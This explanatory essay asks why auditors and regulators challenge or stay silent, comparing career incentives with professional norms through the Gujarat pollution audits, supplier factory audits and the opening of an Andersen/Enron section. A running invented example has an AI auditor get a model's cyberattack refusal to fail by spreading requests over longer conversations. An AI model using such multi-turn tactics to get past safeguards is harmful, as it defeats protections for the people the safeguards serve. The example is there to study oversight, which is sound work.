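# What drives regulators and auditors: career incentives and professional norms

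## Two explanations of why an examiner speaks up or stays silent

Regulators and auditors, both called examiners here, check what firms do and what firms say about themselves. Accountants check company accounts, inspectors measure emissions from factory chimneys, supervisors read banks' loan files, and patent examiners decide whether an invention is new. A few organisations now do similar work on artificial intelligence, testing whether a model is as safe as its maker says. An auditor is a person or body outside the firm that checks the firm's claims or conduct, and is usually called an evaluator in AI. A regulator is a public body, or an official in it, with legal power over the firms it checks.

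Some examiners dispute a firm's account of itself even when doing so harms them, while others see much the same problem and sign off. Career-incentive explanations attribute this difference to how speaking up affects an examiner's pay, fees, promotion and future jobs. Professional-norms explanations attribute it to the standards and peers that define competent work and a valid finding. The difference matters when repairing a system of oversight. If money keeps examiners quiet, the repair is to change who pays and hires them. But if their standards leave out a type of problem, examiners will leave it out too, even when their pay is fully independent.

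### An auditor with a doubt

In an invented case, a developer, meaning a company that builds the most capable AI models, is about to release a new one. The developer makes a safety claim, which is a statement that a risk is low, that a model falls short of some danger threshold, or that a safeguard works. It claims that the model refuses to help anyone plan a cyberattack, and its evidence is a test in which the model refused all 1,000 requests. The developer hires an auditor to check the claim. She finds in the records that every request was a single blunt message. She spends an afternoon spreading the same request over a longer conversation, and in 3 of 40 tries the model gives usable help.

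She has now noticed a problem, which took some curiosity because the records were in order. Next she has to decide whether it is a finding, meaning an observation that her standards and institution recognise as a defect to put on record. It is not obvious that it is one, since her contract may ask her to confirm that the developer ran its test as described, and the developer did. If she does class it as a finding, the next step is to report it, which means writing it down and putting it to the developer rather than mentioning it on a call or letting it drop. The last step is publication. The written report goes first to the developer, whose contract may allow it to cut passages, and only then to outside readers.

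A challenge is a finding, put to the firm or the public, that a claim is false or that the evidence offered does not support it. A challenge reaches the public only if the examiner notices the problem, classes it as part of her job and reports it, and the finding is then published. A reader of a clean report can't tell whether the examiner saw nothing, saw something but thought it outside her job, kept quiet about it, or wrote a paragraph that somebody later removed.

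### Fees, reputation and capture

Economists who study auditing have mostly worked from a definition by Linda DeAngelo. In "Auditor Size and Audit Quality" (1981) she defined the quality of an audit as the probability, as the market assesses it, that an auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report the breach. As a formula:

audit quality = P(discover a breach) × P(report it, given discovery)

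Whether an auditor discovers a breach depends on her skill, time and access, and whether she then reports it depends on her independence from the client. The market's view matters because outsiders cannot watch an audit, so they pay for what they believe the auditor's signature is worth.

In DeAngelo's account, an auditor's willingness to report a breach depends on the income she expects from keeping her clients. Learning a new client's books is expensive, so an auditor who has already done it can earn more from that client in later years than a newcomer could. This gives the client power over her, because it can take that income away by switching auditors. But she has the same kind of income from her other clients, and if they learn that she hid a breach, some will leave or pay less. So an auditor with many clients, none of them dominant, has more to lose from a false report than a small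 one and should be more reliable. Other economists added that a large firm also has more money to lose in a lawsuit. Early critics objected that nobody had measured how much an auditor saves by already knowing a client's books, which the argument about future income depends on.

The trade-off is easy to put in numbers, all of them invented. Suppose the auditor of the AI model will lose 1 million in fees if she reports. If she stays silent and the truth comes out, she will lose 5 million in other business. Reporting costs 1 million for certain. Silence costs 5 million multiplied by the chance of exposure:

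- At a 10% chance of exposure, silence costs 0.5 million on average, so silence pays.
- At a 30% chance, silence costs 1.5 million on average, so reporting pays.

Speaking up and staying silent have the same expected cost when the chance of exposure is 20%, which is the fee at risk divided by the loss from exposure. An auditor with only two other clients, worth 1 million each, can lose at most 2 million, so her break-even chance rises to 50%. With twenty such clients, it falls to 5%. In a market with few possible clients, the fees she could forfeit, which are DeAngelo's deposit, stay small however good she is.

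The decision also depends on who inside the auditing firm bears each loss. Suppose losing the client costs 1 million and exposure costs the firm 5 million. If the partner in charge bears the whole loss of the client, in pay and standing, but only a fifth of the damage from exposure, the partner compares a certain loss of 1 million with a possible loss of 1 million, and loses less on average by staying silent unless exposure is certain. The firm as a whole would lose less on average if the partner wrote the report whenever the chance of exposure was above 20%.

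Kedia, Khan and Rajgopal (2018) found that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, charged the auditor who had signed the accounts in 93 of 533 cases of misrepresented financial statements, or 17%. If that were the chance of exposure, silence would be slightly more profitable than speaking up, given the invented fees above. But 17% is a poor estimate of that chance. It covers only misstatements that came to light, so it overstates the risk of a charge that a silent auditor faces on the day she signs. It also leaves out clients and investors who drop an auditor without waiting for a charge. Kedia and colleagues point out that auditors are unlikely to be complicit in every case, so nobody can say whether 17% is too low a rate of charges. They also found that the SEC was significantly less likely to name one of the largest accounting firms as a defendant.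 That may mean that the largest firms audit better, as DeAngelo would expect, or that they have less to fear, which would weaken the argument from deep pockets.

Psychologists who study bias in auditors have argued that an auditor may sincerely come to believe the answer that benefits her, so incentives can influence her without any cynical calculation.

Regulators receive no client fees, so the career-incentive account of their behaviour focuses on promotion, budgets and later employment. The movement of staff between an overseer and the firms it oversees is called the revolving door. Economists disagree about whether it makes officials stricter or more lenient, but it can affect them even without a bargain. DeChiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, note that past behaviour and industry norms are enough for both sides to know what they stand to gain.

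The best-known economic argument about regulators works on a larger scale. Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) holds that industries as a rule acquire regulation and have it designed and run mainly for their own benefit. An industry can use the state's power to coerce, which no firm has, to obtain subsidies, keep out new rivals, hold down substitutes or fix prices. Stigler's running example was the American quota on oil imports, which by his figures raised the public's bill for petroleum products by 5 billion dollars or more a year. In his account, voters put up with such policies because each one takes only a little from each voter, and learning about all of them would take time. The industry gains a great deal from a single policy and can give a political party the two things it needs, votes and resources. It prefers a quota to a cash subsidy because it would have to share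 the cash with every new firm that entered the business.

Stigler tested the idea on weight limits for trucks. Every American state had them by the early 1930s, and railways wanted tight limits because trucks were taking their short-haul freight. He found that limits were looser in states with more trucks on farms, longer average rail hauls (trucks were little threat to railways over long distances) and a larger share of roads with a good surface. Together these three factors accounted for about half of the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks, where the effect of road quality was statistically weak.

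Stigler's evidence concerns whose interests the rules serve, and it includes no case of an examiner who saw a problem and kept quiet. He discussed individual officials only in his conclusion, where he turned to the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal body that regulated railways and trucking. Economists kept denouncing the commission for favouring the railways. He thought this made no more sense than blaming a grocery chain for selling groceries. He argued that preaching to commissioners would achieve nothing, and that reformers would have to change the commission's political support and "reward commissioners on a basis unrelated to their services to the carriers".

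Later writers drew the theory of capture, in which a regulator or auditor comes to serve the interests of those it checks, from Stigler's article. The article does not use the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese observe in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*. Brezis and Weiss (1997) credit Stigler and a fellow economist, Sam Peltzman, with proposing that regulators are self-interested agents who may not act in the public interest, and they build their own model of officials on that idea. The idea is a fair extension of Stigler's last page, but his statistics do not test it. Even his central thesis has lost some of its authority. A reassessment after fifty years in ProMarket, the online magazine of the Chicago research centre named after Stigler, lists five core weaknesses, the first being that he overclaims.

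### Roles, professions and what counts as a finding

So far the auditor has been weighing outcomes. James March and Johan Olsen, two scholars of organisations, thought that people often follow roles and rules instead. In *The Institutional Dynamics of International Political Orders* (1998), they distinguish two logics of action. Under a logic of consequences, a person compares the likely results of each option with what she wants. Under a logic of appropriateness, she matches the situation to a role and does what the role calls for. The essay is about states and treaties, but the distinction applies to individual action in general. In *The logic of appropriateness* (2004), Olsen and March add that people follow rules because they see them as natural, rightful, expected and legitimate. According to Organizations and Markets' *The Logic of Appropriateness* (2007), such a person asks what kind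 of situation this is, who she is, and what someone like her should do in it.

These questions could lead the auditor of the AI model either to speak up or to stay silent. She may think her job is to protect the people who will rely on her report, and that they need to know a safeguard fails in 3 tries out of 40. Or she may think her job is to verify a test, and that an auditor who starts inventing her own tests has stopped auditing. The second view leads her to stay silent for reasons unrelated to her fee, and she could hold it even if she were wealthy, fearless and about to retire.

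An examiner's role depends a good deal on which group she identifies with. The Harvard political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted the staff of regulatory agencies by this in the closing chapter of "The Politics of Regulation" (1980), a volume he edited. Careerists tie their future and their rewards to the agency. Politicians hope to use it as a springboard to something better outside. Professionals look to members of their own occupation elsewhere, such as other engineers or economists. In *Models of Regulation*, a long review of the volume, DeLong (1982) notes how often its case studies explain what an agency actually does by pointing to professional norms in law, economics, engineering and workplace health.

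Each type would respond differently to a doubtful safety claim. A careerist wants to avoid a scandal that touches the agency, and what counts as a scandal varies between agencies. As DeLong reports from the volume, an official at the Food and Drug Administration dreaded approving a drug that turned out to maim people. Officials worried less about patients who died waiting for a drug the agency had not yet approved. At the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled airline fares and routes, officials feared the bankruptcy of a big carrier much more than high fares for passengers. The same motive therefore leads a careerist at one agency to challenge a firm readily and a careerist at the other to protect it. A politician would likely prefer challenges that make news. A professional's response depends on whether colleagues elsewhere would call the observation a proper finding.

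Wilson's later book "Bureaucracy" (1989) traced officials' choices to their workload, their peers, their professional colleagues elsewhere and their own convictions, according to The Regulatory Review's *What Happens in Real Bureaucracies* (2012). One of his examples was the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair competition. Its lawyers and economists worked under the same statute, but the lawyers leaned towards clear violations they could prove in court, while the economists wanted cases that would bring consumers the largest gain and were often unimpressed by the lawyers' cases. Lawyers who hoped to leave for private practice also had a career reason to prefer winnable cases, so professional norms may not fully explain the difference.

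Readers have disagreed about which account Wilson's 1980 volume supports. Kirkus Reviews' *The Politics of Regulation* described the book's model as crudely economic, with officials who act to further their own careers. DeLong found that the book stresses professional standards and the force of ideas, and that its editor thought capture theory much too simple and doubted that any single explanation of regulation would do. They probably differed because a wish for the respect of one's profession can count as either a career incentive or a professional norm.

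Besides earning its members respect, a profession teaches them what to notice. In "The System of Professions" (1988), the sociologist Andrew Abbott described professional work as diagnosis, inference and treatment, and argued that professions compete for the right to do this work on particular kinds of problems. To diagnose a case, a professional first gathers information, using rules about which evidence is relevant and valid, and then matches it to a problem the profession recognises. Evidence that the rules exclude can't affect the diagnosis. Over a few decades, neurologists and then psychiatrists took over troubles that people had once taken to clergymen, and the facts recorded about sufferers changed as a result.

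Abbott's two parts of diagnosis correspond closely to the step of classing, which DeAngelo's definition omits. DeAngelo takes a breach as given and asks whether the auditor finds and reports it. That simplification may be tolerable in accounting, which has long rulebooks, but it leaves out much of the problem in fields where people still argue about what a breach is.

A standard does its sorting through quite ordinary provisions. It fixes what the auditor examines, which evidence she may use, and how large a failure has to be before she records it. Take the 3 successes in 40 tries and suppose three different standards:

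- She must establish whether the developer ran the test it described and recorded the results faithfully. It did. She has no finding, and her 40 tries were outside the job.
- She must establish whether the safeguard holds against methods that a determined user would try. A single success is now a finding.
- She must run a fixed list of 500 prompts and record a defect if more than 1% succeed. Her afternoon produced a rate of 7.5%, but with prompts that are not on the list. She can propose a longer list for next year.

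The model is equally unsafe and the auditor equally honest in all three cases. Most reporting forms also have a space for other observations, where she might record her 3 successes. If the firm doesn't have to respond to what she writes there, it counts only as a remark, and the official result of the audit is still a pass.

There are decent reasons for standards to exclude some concerns. Without a minimum size for a defect, a report fills up with trivia and readers can miss the serious item. A fixed method allows a second auditor to repeat the work, and it protects the firm from an examiner with a grudge or a pet theory. It can also protect the examiner, because an auditor who can point to a numbered clause has an easier conversation with an angry client than one who can only say that something worried her. Standards can therefore lead to challenges as well as prevent them, partly by making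 it easier for an examiner to raise one.

The British accounting scholar Michael Power was less forgiving. "The Audit Society" (1997) describes how auditing in Britain spread in the 1980s and 1990s from company accounts to hospitals, universities and environmental management. Auditors could not readily judge whether a doctor treated patients well or a lecturer taught well, so they checked whether the organisation had a procedure for monitoring treatment or teaching, and whether someone had followed it and signed the form. Organisations learned to build procedures that leave a paper trail, and the audits went well, but the link between the records and the quality of the work was still largely taken on faith. The developer's log of 1,000 refusals suits this kind of audit well. What a patient attacker could get out of the model is much harder to verify in a way that another auditor would accept.

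Checking procedures has some value, because a firm with working internal controls will catch errors that no visitor could find in two weeks, and an outsider cannot redo all of the firm's work. But readers can mistake a statement about the controls for a statement about the danger. An economist might add that procedural audits also suit everyone financially, because they are quick, upset few clients, and are easy to defend in court. Power's observation is compatible with that. An auditor can check procedures because it pays, because her training taught her that this is what an audit is, or for both reasons.

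### Why counting challenges cannot settle it

It would be convenient if each account predicted a different number of challenges. They do not, as some more invented numbers show. Let an auditor notice 80% of serious problems, class half of those as findings, report half of her findings, and see 90% of what she reports survive into print. The chance that a serious problem ends in a published challenge is

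0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.18, or 18%.

If a change in how she is paid leads her to report every finding, the reporting step rises from 0.5 to 1 and the result is 36%. If her pay stays the same but the standard widens so that every problem she notices counts as a finding, the classing step rises from 0.5 to 1 and the result is again 36%. Someone who sees only published reports cannot tell which reform doubled the rate. Nor can they explain the original 18%, which could come from timid auditors with a broad standard or brave ones with a narrow standard. In practice, outsiders can tell even less, because they rarely know how many serious problems there were.

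Records made between the steps are more helpful. If an auditor's working notes describe a problem that is missing from her list of findings, she lost it at classing. If a finding appears in a draft but not in the final text, someone dropped it at reporting or publication. A second, independent measurement of the same thing can show that a problem existed, but cannot by itself show where the auditor lost it.

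Even with good records, we cannot match each step to only one of the two explanations. Fees can affect noticing, because an auditor who knows that a line of questioning will annoy the client may never start on it. They can also affect classing, when an auditor calls a borderline observation immaterial shortly before the contract is up for renewal. Norms affect reporting too, in any profession that teaches its members that silence about a known defect is a disgrace. And an auditor who expects a developer to strike out a paragraph may not bother to write it, so the records show a failure to report when the weakness is in publishing.

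The two kinds of motive also shape each other over time. March and Olsen describe several ways in which the logics of consequences and appropriateness may be related. One is that people follow whichever logic is clearer. An examiner will then tend to weigh the consequences when standards are vague and fees are plain, and to follow the standard when it is exact and the consequences are hard to foresee. On this reading, money would matter most in a young field of auditing that still lacks settled standards.

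Another possibility they describe is that people start by calculating their interests and end up following rules. They enter a relationship for instrumental reasons, develop habits and identities within it, and pass these on to their successors. Suppose a small auditing firm once agreed to check only the developer's own tests because it needed the contract. Ten years later, its new recruits learn that this is the scope of a proper audit. They aren't trying to protect a fee, and interviews would show that they are sincere. The professional-norms account would describe them correctly, even though the norm began with an incentive.

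This is consistent with Stigler's article, which treats professions as interest groups that use state licences to keep competitors out, although he admitted that his statistics on when American states licensed barbers, lawyers, dentists and others were not robust. By the same reasoning, an industry that helps write the standards for its own audit has no need to put pressure on the auditor afterwards.

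Careers also affect whom people identify with. According to March and Olsen (2005), in *Elaborating the “New Institutionalism”*, this identification depends partly on how long people stay, how quickly they are promoted, and what job offers they get from outside. An official who might get a job at the firm she is examining may therefore go easy on it as a future employer. She may also, with no thought of gain, start to regard the firm's engineers as the colleagues whose judgement counts.

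Some scholars have concluded that the two logics overlap too much to be useful, and Organizations and Markets cites one such critique. A committed economist can always redescribe a norm as a long-run interest in reputation, and a committed sociologist can describe self-interest as the rule people follow in a market. March and Olsen accept both points but keep the distinction because the two logics offer different explanations of action and different bases for change. The distinction is useful for studying examiners because one can look for occasions when only pay or only the standard changed and see what the examiners did next. Read strictly, the two accounts predict different behavior in those cases.

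| What changes | Career-incentive account | Professional-norms account |
|---|---|---|
| **Fees:** a third party, no longer the firm, chooses and pays the auditor | Auditors report more of what they already class as findings | Little change while the standard stays the same |
| **Job prospects:** the firm becomes a likely future employer | Conduct shifts at once towards whatever gets an examiner hired, whether that is leniency or a display of skill | Little change at first; a slow shift if examiners come to see the firm's staff as their peers |
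| **Standards:** a new rule counts a further kind of problem as a defect | Little change where reporting it still costs the auditor the client | Findings of the new kind appear, with no change in pay |
| **Peers:** examiners work among different colleagues | Little change unless those colleagues decide pay or promotion | Examiners move towards what the new colleagues regard as competent work |

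## Pollution auditors in Gujarat and labour auditors in supplier factories

Economists tested the first change in that table on industrial plants in Gujarat by having a third party choose and pay the auditors while the standard stayed the same. Gujarat is one of India's fastest-growing industrial states and has three of the country's five most polluted rivers. Researchers have not run a comparable experiment on the auditors who check working conditions in factories that supply large brands. But they do have detailed records of who was on each audit team, which provide some evidence on training and familiarity, two factors the Gujarat experiment did not vary.

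### Audits that cost less than the measurements

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat introduced yearly environmental audits for the more polluting plants, because government inspections seemed to be failing. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes how the system worked. Each plant hired and paid an audit firm. The auditors had to visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure a set list of pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and send a report to the plant and the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

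The scheme had safeguards against the conflict of interest. Each audit team needed members with degrees in environmental engineering, chemical engineering, chemistry and biology. No audit firm could serve the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor who filed inaccurate reports. But regulators, auditors and plants told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. The regulator's review of them was mostly a formality. Industry asked the High Court to scrap the audit requirement on the grounds that the regulator did not follow up on the reports, but lost the case.

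Low fees explain much of the auditors' misreporting. Plants that reported paying for an audit paid about 24,000 rupees on average, or roughly 480 dollars, and people in the trade said a report could be bought for 10,000 to 15,000 rupees. Most of the plants made textiles, and a real audit of a textile plant, with three visits and laboratory analysis, cost roughly 40,000 rupees. At these prices, some auditors cannot have taken all the readings they reported. They failed to notice problems, so they never faced the choice of whether to speak up.

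### Random assignment, a central pool and backchecks

The experiment ran in 2009 and 2010 and covered all 473 plants that were subject to these audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers drew lots. In the control group, 240 plants stayed in the old system, while the other 233 moved to a new one with four changes:

- The researchers picked an auditor for each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
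- The auditor received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover an average audit and leave a small profit.
- Staff of engineering colleges backchecked a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They arrived unannounced, typically ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same points with the same methods.
- In the second year, the auditor's fee depended on how closely her readings matched the backchecks.

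To score an auditor, the researchers first calculated a gap for each pollutant:

gap = (auditor's reading − backcheck reading) ÷ standard deviation of backcheck readings

The standard deviation measures how widely readings are spread, and dividing by it puts different pollutants on one scale. The researchers averaged the gaps for water pollutants and air pollutants separately, then averaged the two results. A score of 0 means the auditor matched the backchecks on average, and a score of −1 means she reported pollution one standard deviation too low. The more accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

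Each visit had a 20% chance of a backcheck, in which someone repeated the auditor's measurements. If backchecks are independent across visits, an auditor who invents her readings on ten visits has an 89% chance of being backchecked at least once (1 − 0.8¹⁰). In the first year the researchers announced no penalty for a bad score, though auditors could guess that a poor record might lose them later work.

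The researchers estimated that doing the work properly cost about 26,000 rupees more than skipping the measurements, while the new, higher fee was only 21,000 rupees above the usual price. An auditor who switched from inventing readings to taking them would therefore have made slightly less profit per audit, on average.

### What happened to the reports and the pollution

Near the end of the second year, the engineering colleges also backchecked a sample of plants in the old system without warning the auditors. The auditors' readings differed most clearly from the backchecks for suspended particulate matter, the dust and soot in chimney gas, which had a limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. In the old system, 73% of auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, a range that looked realistic but still passed. Only 19% of backcheck readings fell in that range. Auditors reported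 that 7% of plants exceeded the limit, while the backchecks found that 59% did.

The audit readings bunched under the limit, but the backchecks did not. Both would have bunched if plants had cleaned up just enough to pass, or if a captured regulator had set the limit at a level that most plants narrowly met. Some of the gap between audits and backchecks may exist because plants knew when the auditor was coming. They could have switched on their filters for the day and switched them off before the unannounced backcheck. But this doesn't explain well why the gap shrank sharply under the new system, where plants also knew the audit dates in advance.

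The backchecks also found more very clean chimneys than the auditors had reported. An auditor who had measured a clean chimney would have had good reason to report it, since the reading was true and would please the client. Duflo and colleagues suggest that it was cheaper to write down a narrow pass by default than to sample properly and document a very low reading, which fits the evidence from prices. Much of the apparent misreporting probably occurred because auditors had not measured properly, a practice the low fees had encouraged.

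Across all pollutants, 56% of backcheck readings in the old system were within the limit, and auditors' readings were 29 percentage points more likely to comply. The new system cut this false reporting by 23 points, or about 80%, but for particulates, 39% of auditors' readings still fell just under the limit, compared with 14% of backchecks.

In a survey about six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system than at plants in the old one. Water pollution accounted for most of this difference, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. The difference depends partly on a few plants in the old system with extremely high readings. Capping readings at the 99th percentile reduces the estimate to 0.11, although the researchers had reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine.

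The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts in pollution and many of them remained over the limit. This is unsurprising given how the regulator responds to violations. When its own inspectors found pollution less than 1.5 times the limit, fewer than 10% of its responses were closure warnings or orders to cut off the power. When they found pollution more than ten times the limit, more than 70% were. Accurate audits therefore mattered most to the plants furthest over the limit, because they had the most to fear from the regulator.

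More scrutiny without better incentives achieved less. In a parallel experiment, recently retired staff of the regulator carried out extra inspections, which raised the average from two to four per plant a year. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), which gave early results to the study's funder, reports that the extra inspections led to more citations for violations but no statistically significant fall in pollution, and attributes this to the distance between an inspection and any actual sanction. "The Value of Regulatory Discretion" (2018), by the same economists, gives a second reason, which is that inspections assigned at random found fewer extreme polluters than those the regulator targeted itself.

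### Which part of the package worked

The experiment does not show which of the changes made auditors more truthful, because the researchers introduced random assignment, the fixed fee and backchecks together. The sample was too small to test each one separately. They argue that each change depends on the others. If only the fee rose, an auditor could pocket the extra money or hand some of it back to the plant. Backchecks alone would leave plants free to choose auditors with a reputation for leniency. Random assignment at the old fee would leave auditors unable to afford the measurements.

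Auditors in the new system were first paid for accuracy a year after the other changes began, so the effect of that pay can be roughly separated from the rest. Reported pollution at plants in the new system drifted down during the first year, then jumped at the start of the second by 0.26 standard deviations relative to that trend, while reports from the old system stayed flat. The researchers did not randomise the timing, so something else that changed at the same time could be responsible, but the pattern is what one would expect if paying for accuracy had its own effect. The evidence for backchecks is weaker. Auditors in the old system reported more accurately if a college had recently backchecked one of their plants, perhaps because they realised it could happen again.

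The best evidence on whether incentives or norms matter more comes from comparing the same audit firm under both systems. Nine firms worked in both in the first year and fifteen in the second. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant when it worked under the new rules, so the improvement did not come from better firms joining the scheme. The firm's training and the legal limits were also the same in both systems, so a professional standard it carried from job to job cannot explain the difference. A comparison of each firm's reports with the backchecks gave an estimate of similar size, but it was less certain, with a p-value of 0.12.

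Professional norms could still explain the result if auditors came to see their role differently. When the plant was their client, they may have seen themselves as selling a document the law required. When someone working with the regulator assigned them to the plant, they may have seen themselves as inspecting it on the regulator's behalf. In March and Olsen's terms, they would then have been following the rule for a different situation. The experiment can't rule this out, because it changed who appointed auditors and how they were paid at the same time. But the jump at the start of accuracy pay is harder to explain by a change of role, since auditors had already worked under the new arrangement for a year.

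Many auditors in the old system had the right degrees but still filed invented numbers. They rarely had to judge what counted as a violation, because the law set a limit for each pollutant and any reading above it was a violation. Gujarat is therefore a strong test of what incentives do when everyone agrees on what a violation is, but we can learn little from it about fields where people disagree.

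The researchers are cautious about generalizing the result. They observed only two years, and the colleges might eventually collude with the auditors. Because financial auditors need time to learn a client's books, the researchers suggest assigning them for several years at a time. For AI, *Outsider Oversight* (2022) favours versions of the same idea, with a regulator choosing auditors or a central fund paying them.

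### Who records more violations in a factory

Many multinational companies make their suppliers follow a code of conduct on matters such as working hours, wages and fire safety, and send private auditors to check. These audits can fail badly. In 2012 auditors certified that a factory in Pakistan met a respected standard for working conditions. Weeks later a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some trapped by locked emergency exits and barred windows.

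In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), Short, Toffel and Hugill analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, about 70% of them in China. A single large auditing company conducted all the audits between 2004 and 2009. Its auditors used a checklist with yes-or-no items such as blocked exits, missing first-aid supplies, child labour and unpaid minimum wages, and recorded an average of 6.5 violations per audit.

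The researchers compared audits of the same factory at different times, so lasting differences between factories, such as size or industry, could not explain the results. They also adjusted for the year, the number of auditors and how many audits the factory had already had. The last adjustment matters because auditors typically recorded almost one fewer violation in a factory's second audit than in its first, either because the factory had fixed problems or because it had learned what to hide.

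The table shows the estimated effect of each feature on the number of violations in an audit. The last column shows whether the result remained statistically significant in two smaller samples, one limited to teams of at least two auditors and the other excluding each factory's first audit.

| Feature of the audit | Difference in recorded violations | Significant in both smaller samples? |
|---|---|---|
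| The supplier or its agent pays, rather than the brand | −0.55 | Yes |
| A team member has audited the factory before | −0.28 | No |
| The best-trained member has taken one more course in auditing skills | +0.14 | No |
| The longest-serving member has been at the company for seven years rather than two | +0.57 | Yes |
| All-female team, compared with an all-male one | +0.35 | Yes |
| Mixed team, compared with an all-male one | +0.43 | Yes |
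| A team member has a graduate degree | +0.18, not distinguishable from zero | No |

Who pays matters here too, since audits recorded about 8% fewer violations when the supplier or an agent paid. Four extra training courses were associated with a similarly large increase in recorded violations, though that is a lot of training, as the best-trained member of a typical team had taken about two courses. Almost all earlier research on private auditors had looked only at financial conflicts of interest.

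The effect of the fee looks much smaller than in Gujarat. Part of the reason may be that brands nearly always decided which factories the auditors would visit and who would pay. Most of these suppliers probably couldn't shop around for a lenient auditor, as plant owners in Gujarat could. If so, letting a company choose its auditor does more damage than having it pay for the audit. The comparison is only suggestive, because one study measured false reports and the other counted violations.

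Later work by the same group also suggests that it matters whom the auditor serves. Palmarozzo, Short and Toffel (2020), in *Auditor Independence and Outsourcing*, used data from a global clothing brand and found that the brand's own auditors outperformed independent ones. The brand's auditors are independent of the factory but not of the brand, which has a reason to find problems such as locked fire exits before journalists do. An outside company has to keep its customers happy and its costs down. In a review summarised in Harvard Business School's *The Integrity of Private Third-Party Compliance Monitoring*, Short and Toffel report that outside monitors tend to be more lenient when they have a long relationship with the firm, can sell it other services or face more competition.

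### Noticing and classing on the factory floor

The differences unrelated to fees are individually small, but they are hard to explain if auditors see everything and report whatever earns them money. Managers of auditing companies told Short and colleagues that experienced auditors learn tricks, such as how to tell that a factory employs children when none are there on the day. The training courses covered how to detect a doctored payroll, which helps auditors notice more, and how to interpret national labour laws. Knowing the law also helps with classing, because an auditor can recognise that a practice she has seen is a violation.

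Experience can also make auditors less likely to cite violations. Older research on government inspectors found that newcomers wrote up every violation, while veterans trusted their own judgement and let minor ones go. Short and colleagues therefore expected the number of violations reported to rise with an auditor's years of service and then level off, and it did. This pattern does not prove their explanation, since auditors may simply stop getting better at finding violations.

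The paper offers several possible reasons why women record more violations. Most workers in these industries are women, and interviewees said that female workers talk more openly to female auditors, so a team with a woman on it may learn of more violations. Research on public officials also suggests that women apply rules more strictly, perhaps because people with less standing in an organisation rely more on its rules for authority. If so, female auditors may be more likely to class a problem as a violation and report it, even if they notice no more problems than men do. The data had no information on the make-up of each factory's workforce, which would have helped to tell the two explanations apart.

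Auditors who return to a factory record fewer problems, and this finding is just as ambiguous. A returning auditor may look mainly where she found problems last time, she may have come to see things as the managers do, or the managers may now feel comfortable enough to offer her a bribe. Several managers said that sending the same people back makes an audit quicker and cheaper, so the company also has an incentive to do so. The lower count fits the professional-norms account if the auditor has adopted the managers' outlook, and the career-incentive account if she has taken a bribe.

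All of these interpretations rest on one measure, the number of violations that auditors recorded. Nobody went back to the factories to measure again, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat, so a team that records more violations may be more perceptive, more honest or just fussier. The study also left out subjects that auditors interpret differently from one country to another, including the right to organise and bargain collectively. This made the counts comparable, but it removed the cases in which auditors are most likely to disagree about what a violation is, so the study probably understates how much their classifications vary.

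The company did not assign auditors at random either. It said that it chose them by language, availability and the need for a qualified lead auditor on each team, and the researchers found no sign that it sent its best people to the worst factories. They describe their results as quite robust, which is fair for experience, sex and who pays but generous for training and earlier visits. Those estimates shrink by roughly a third or more in both smaller samples and could then be due to chance.

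### Is training just another career incentive?

Auditors may take courses to get ahead, so training could reflect career incentives rather than professional norms. At this company, lead auditors had taken an average of 5.5 courses in auditing skills, compared with 2.6 for other auditors. Those with the most courses may be more ambitious and record more violations to impress their superiors, or because they have more to lose if a scandal exposes a careless audit.

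Some of the evidence counts against this. Every team needed a lead auditor, and the study measured training by the team's best-trained member, so it was not simply comparing leads with juniors. It also adjusted for age and years of service. Training in how to audit predicted more violations. If that were mainly because taking courses is a sign of ambition, other qualifications should predict more violations too. But training in the rules of outside certification schemes, which an auditor could presumably take to another employer, made no detectable difference, and neither did training provided by the brands.

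A graduate degree is a large investment in a career, but it is a weaker test of ambition's effect than it seems. It shows no clear effect, but the estimate is imprecise. It is compatible with anything from about 2% fewer violations to about 8% more, so the effect could be as large as that of one training course, or even three. It is also unclear whether ambition should make auditors more or less thorough. Suppliers or their agents paid for more than half of the audits, so an auditor who wanted a promotion might have done better not to upset them. If the brands' opinion mattered more, being thorough would have been the better strategy.

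The objection also confuses the reason for taking a course with its effect. An auditor who signs up only because she wants to lead a team may still learn to compare time cards with production records, and then find unpaid overtime that she used to miss. A company could therefore reward training, and the incentive would work by changing what its auditors know. To separate the effects of ambition and knowledge, a researcher would have to offer places on a course by lottery, keep pay and promotion the same for everyone, and send a second team to repeat the measurements. Short and colleagues call for field experiments on which kinds of training most improve auditors' objectivity.

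## Arthur Andersen and Enron: when a firm overruled its own standards experts

A count of recorded violations can't show whether an auditor missed a problem or saw it and let it go. The collapse of Enron, a Houston energy company, is better documented. Investigators later obtained the internal e-mails, slides and meeting notes of its auditor, Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms. Some of Andersen's accounting experts had objected to Enron's dealings as early as May 1999, two and a half years before Enron filed for bankruptcy.

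The experts belonged to the Professional Standards Group, an internal unit that advised Andersen's other auditors on accounting questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Auditor Complained About Enron in 1999*. An audit team could ask the group how the rules applied to a doubtful transaction, but the team still dealt with the client. David Duncan, the partner who led the Enron team, had to keep Enron's business. Both groups worked for Andersen and applied the same rules to the same transactions, but the audit team had a much more direct stake in Enron's fee.

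### Debts and losses that Enron kept off its books

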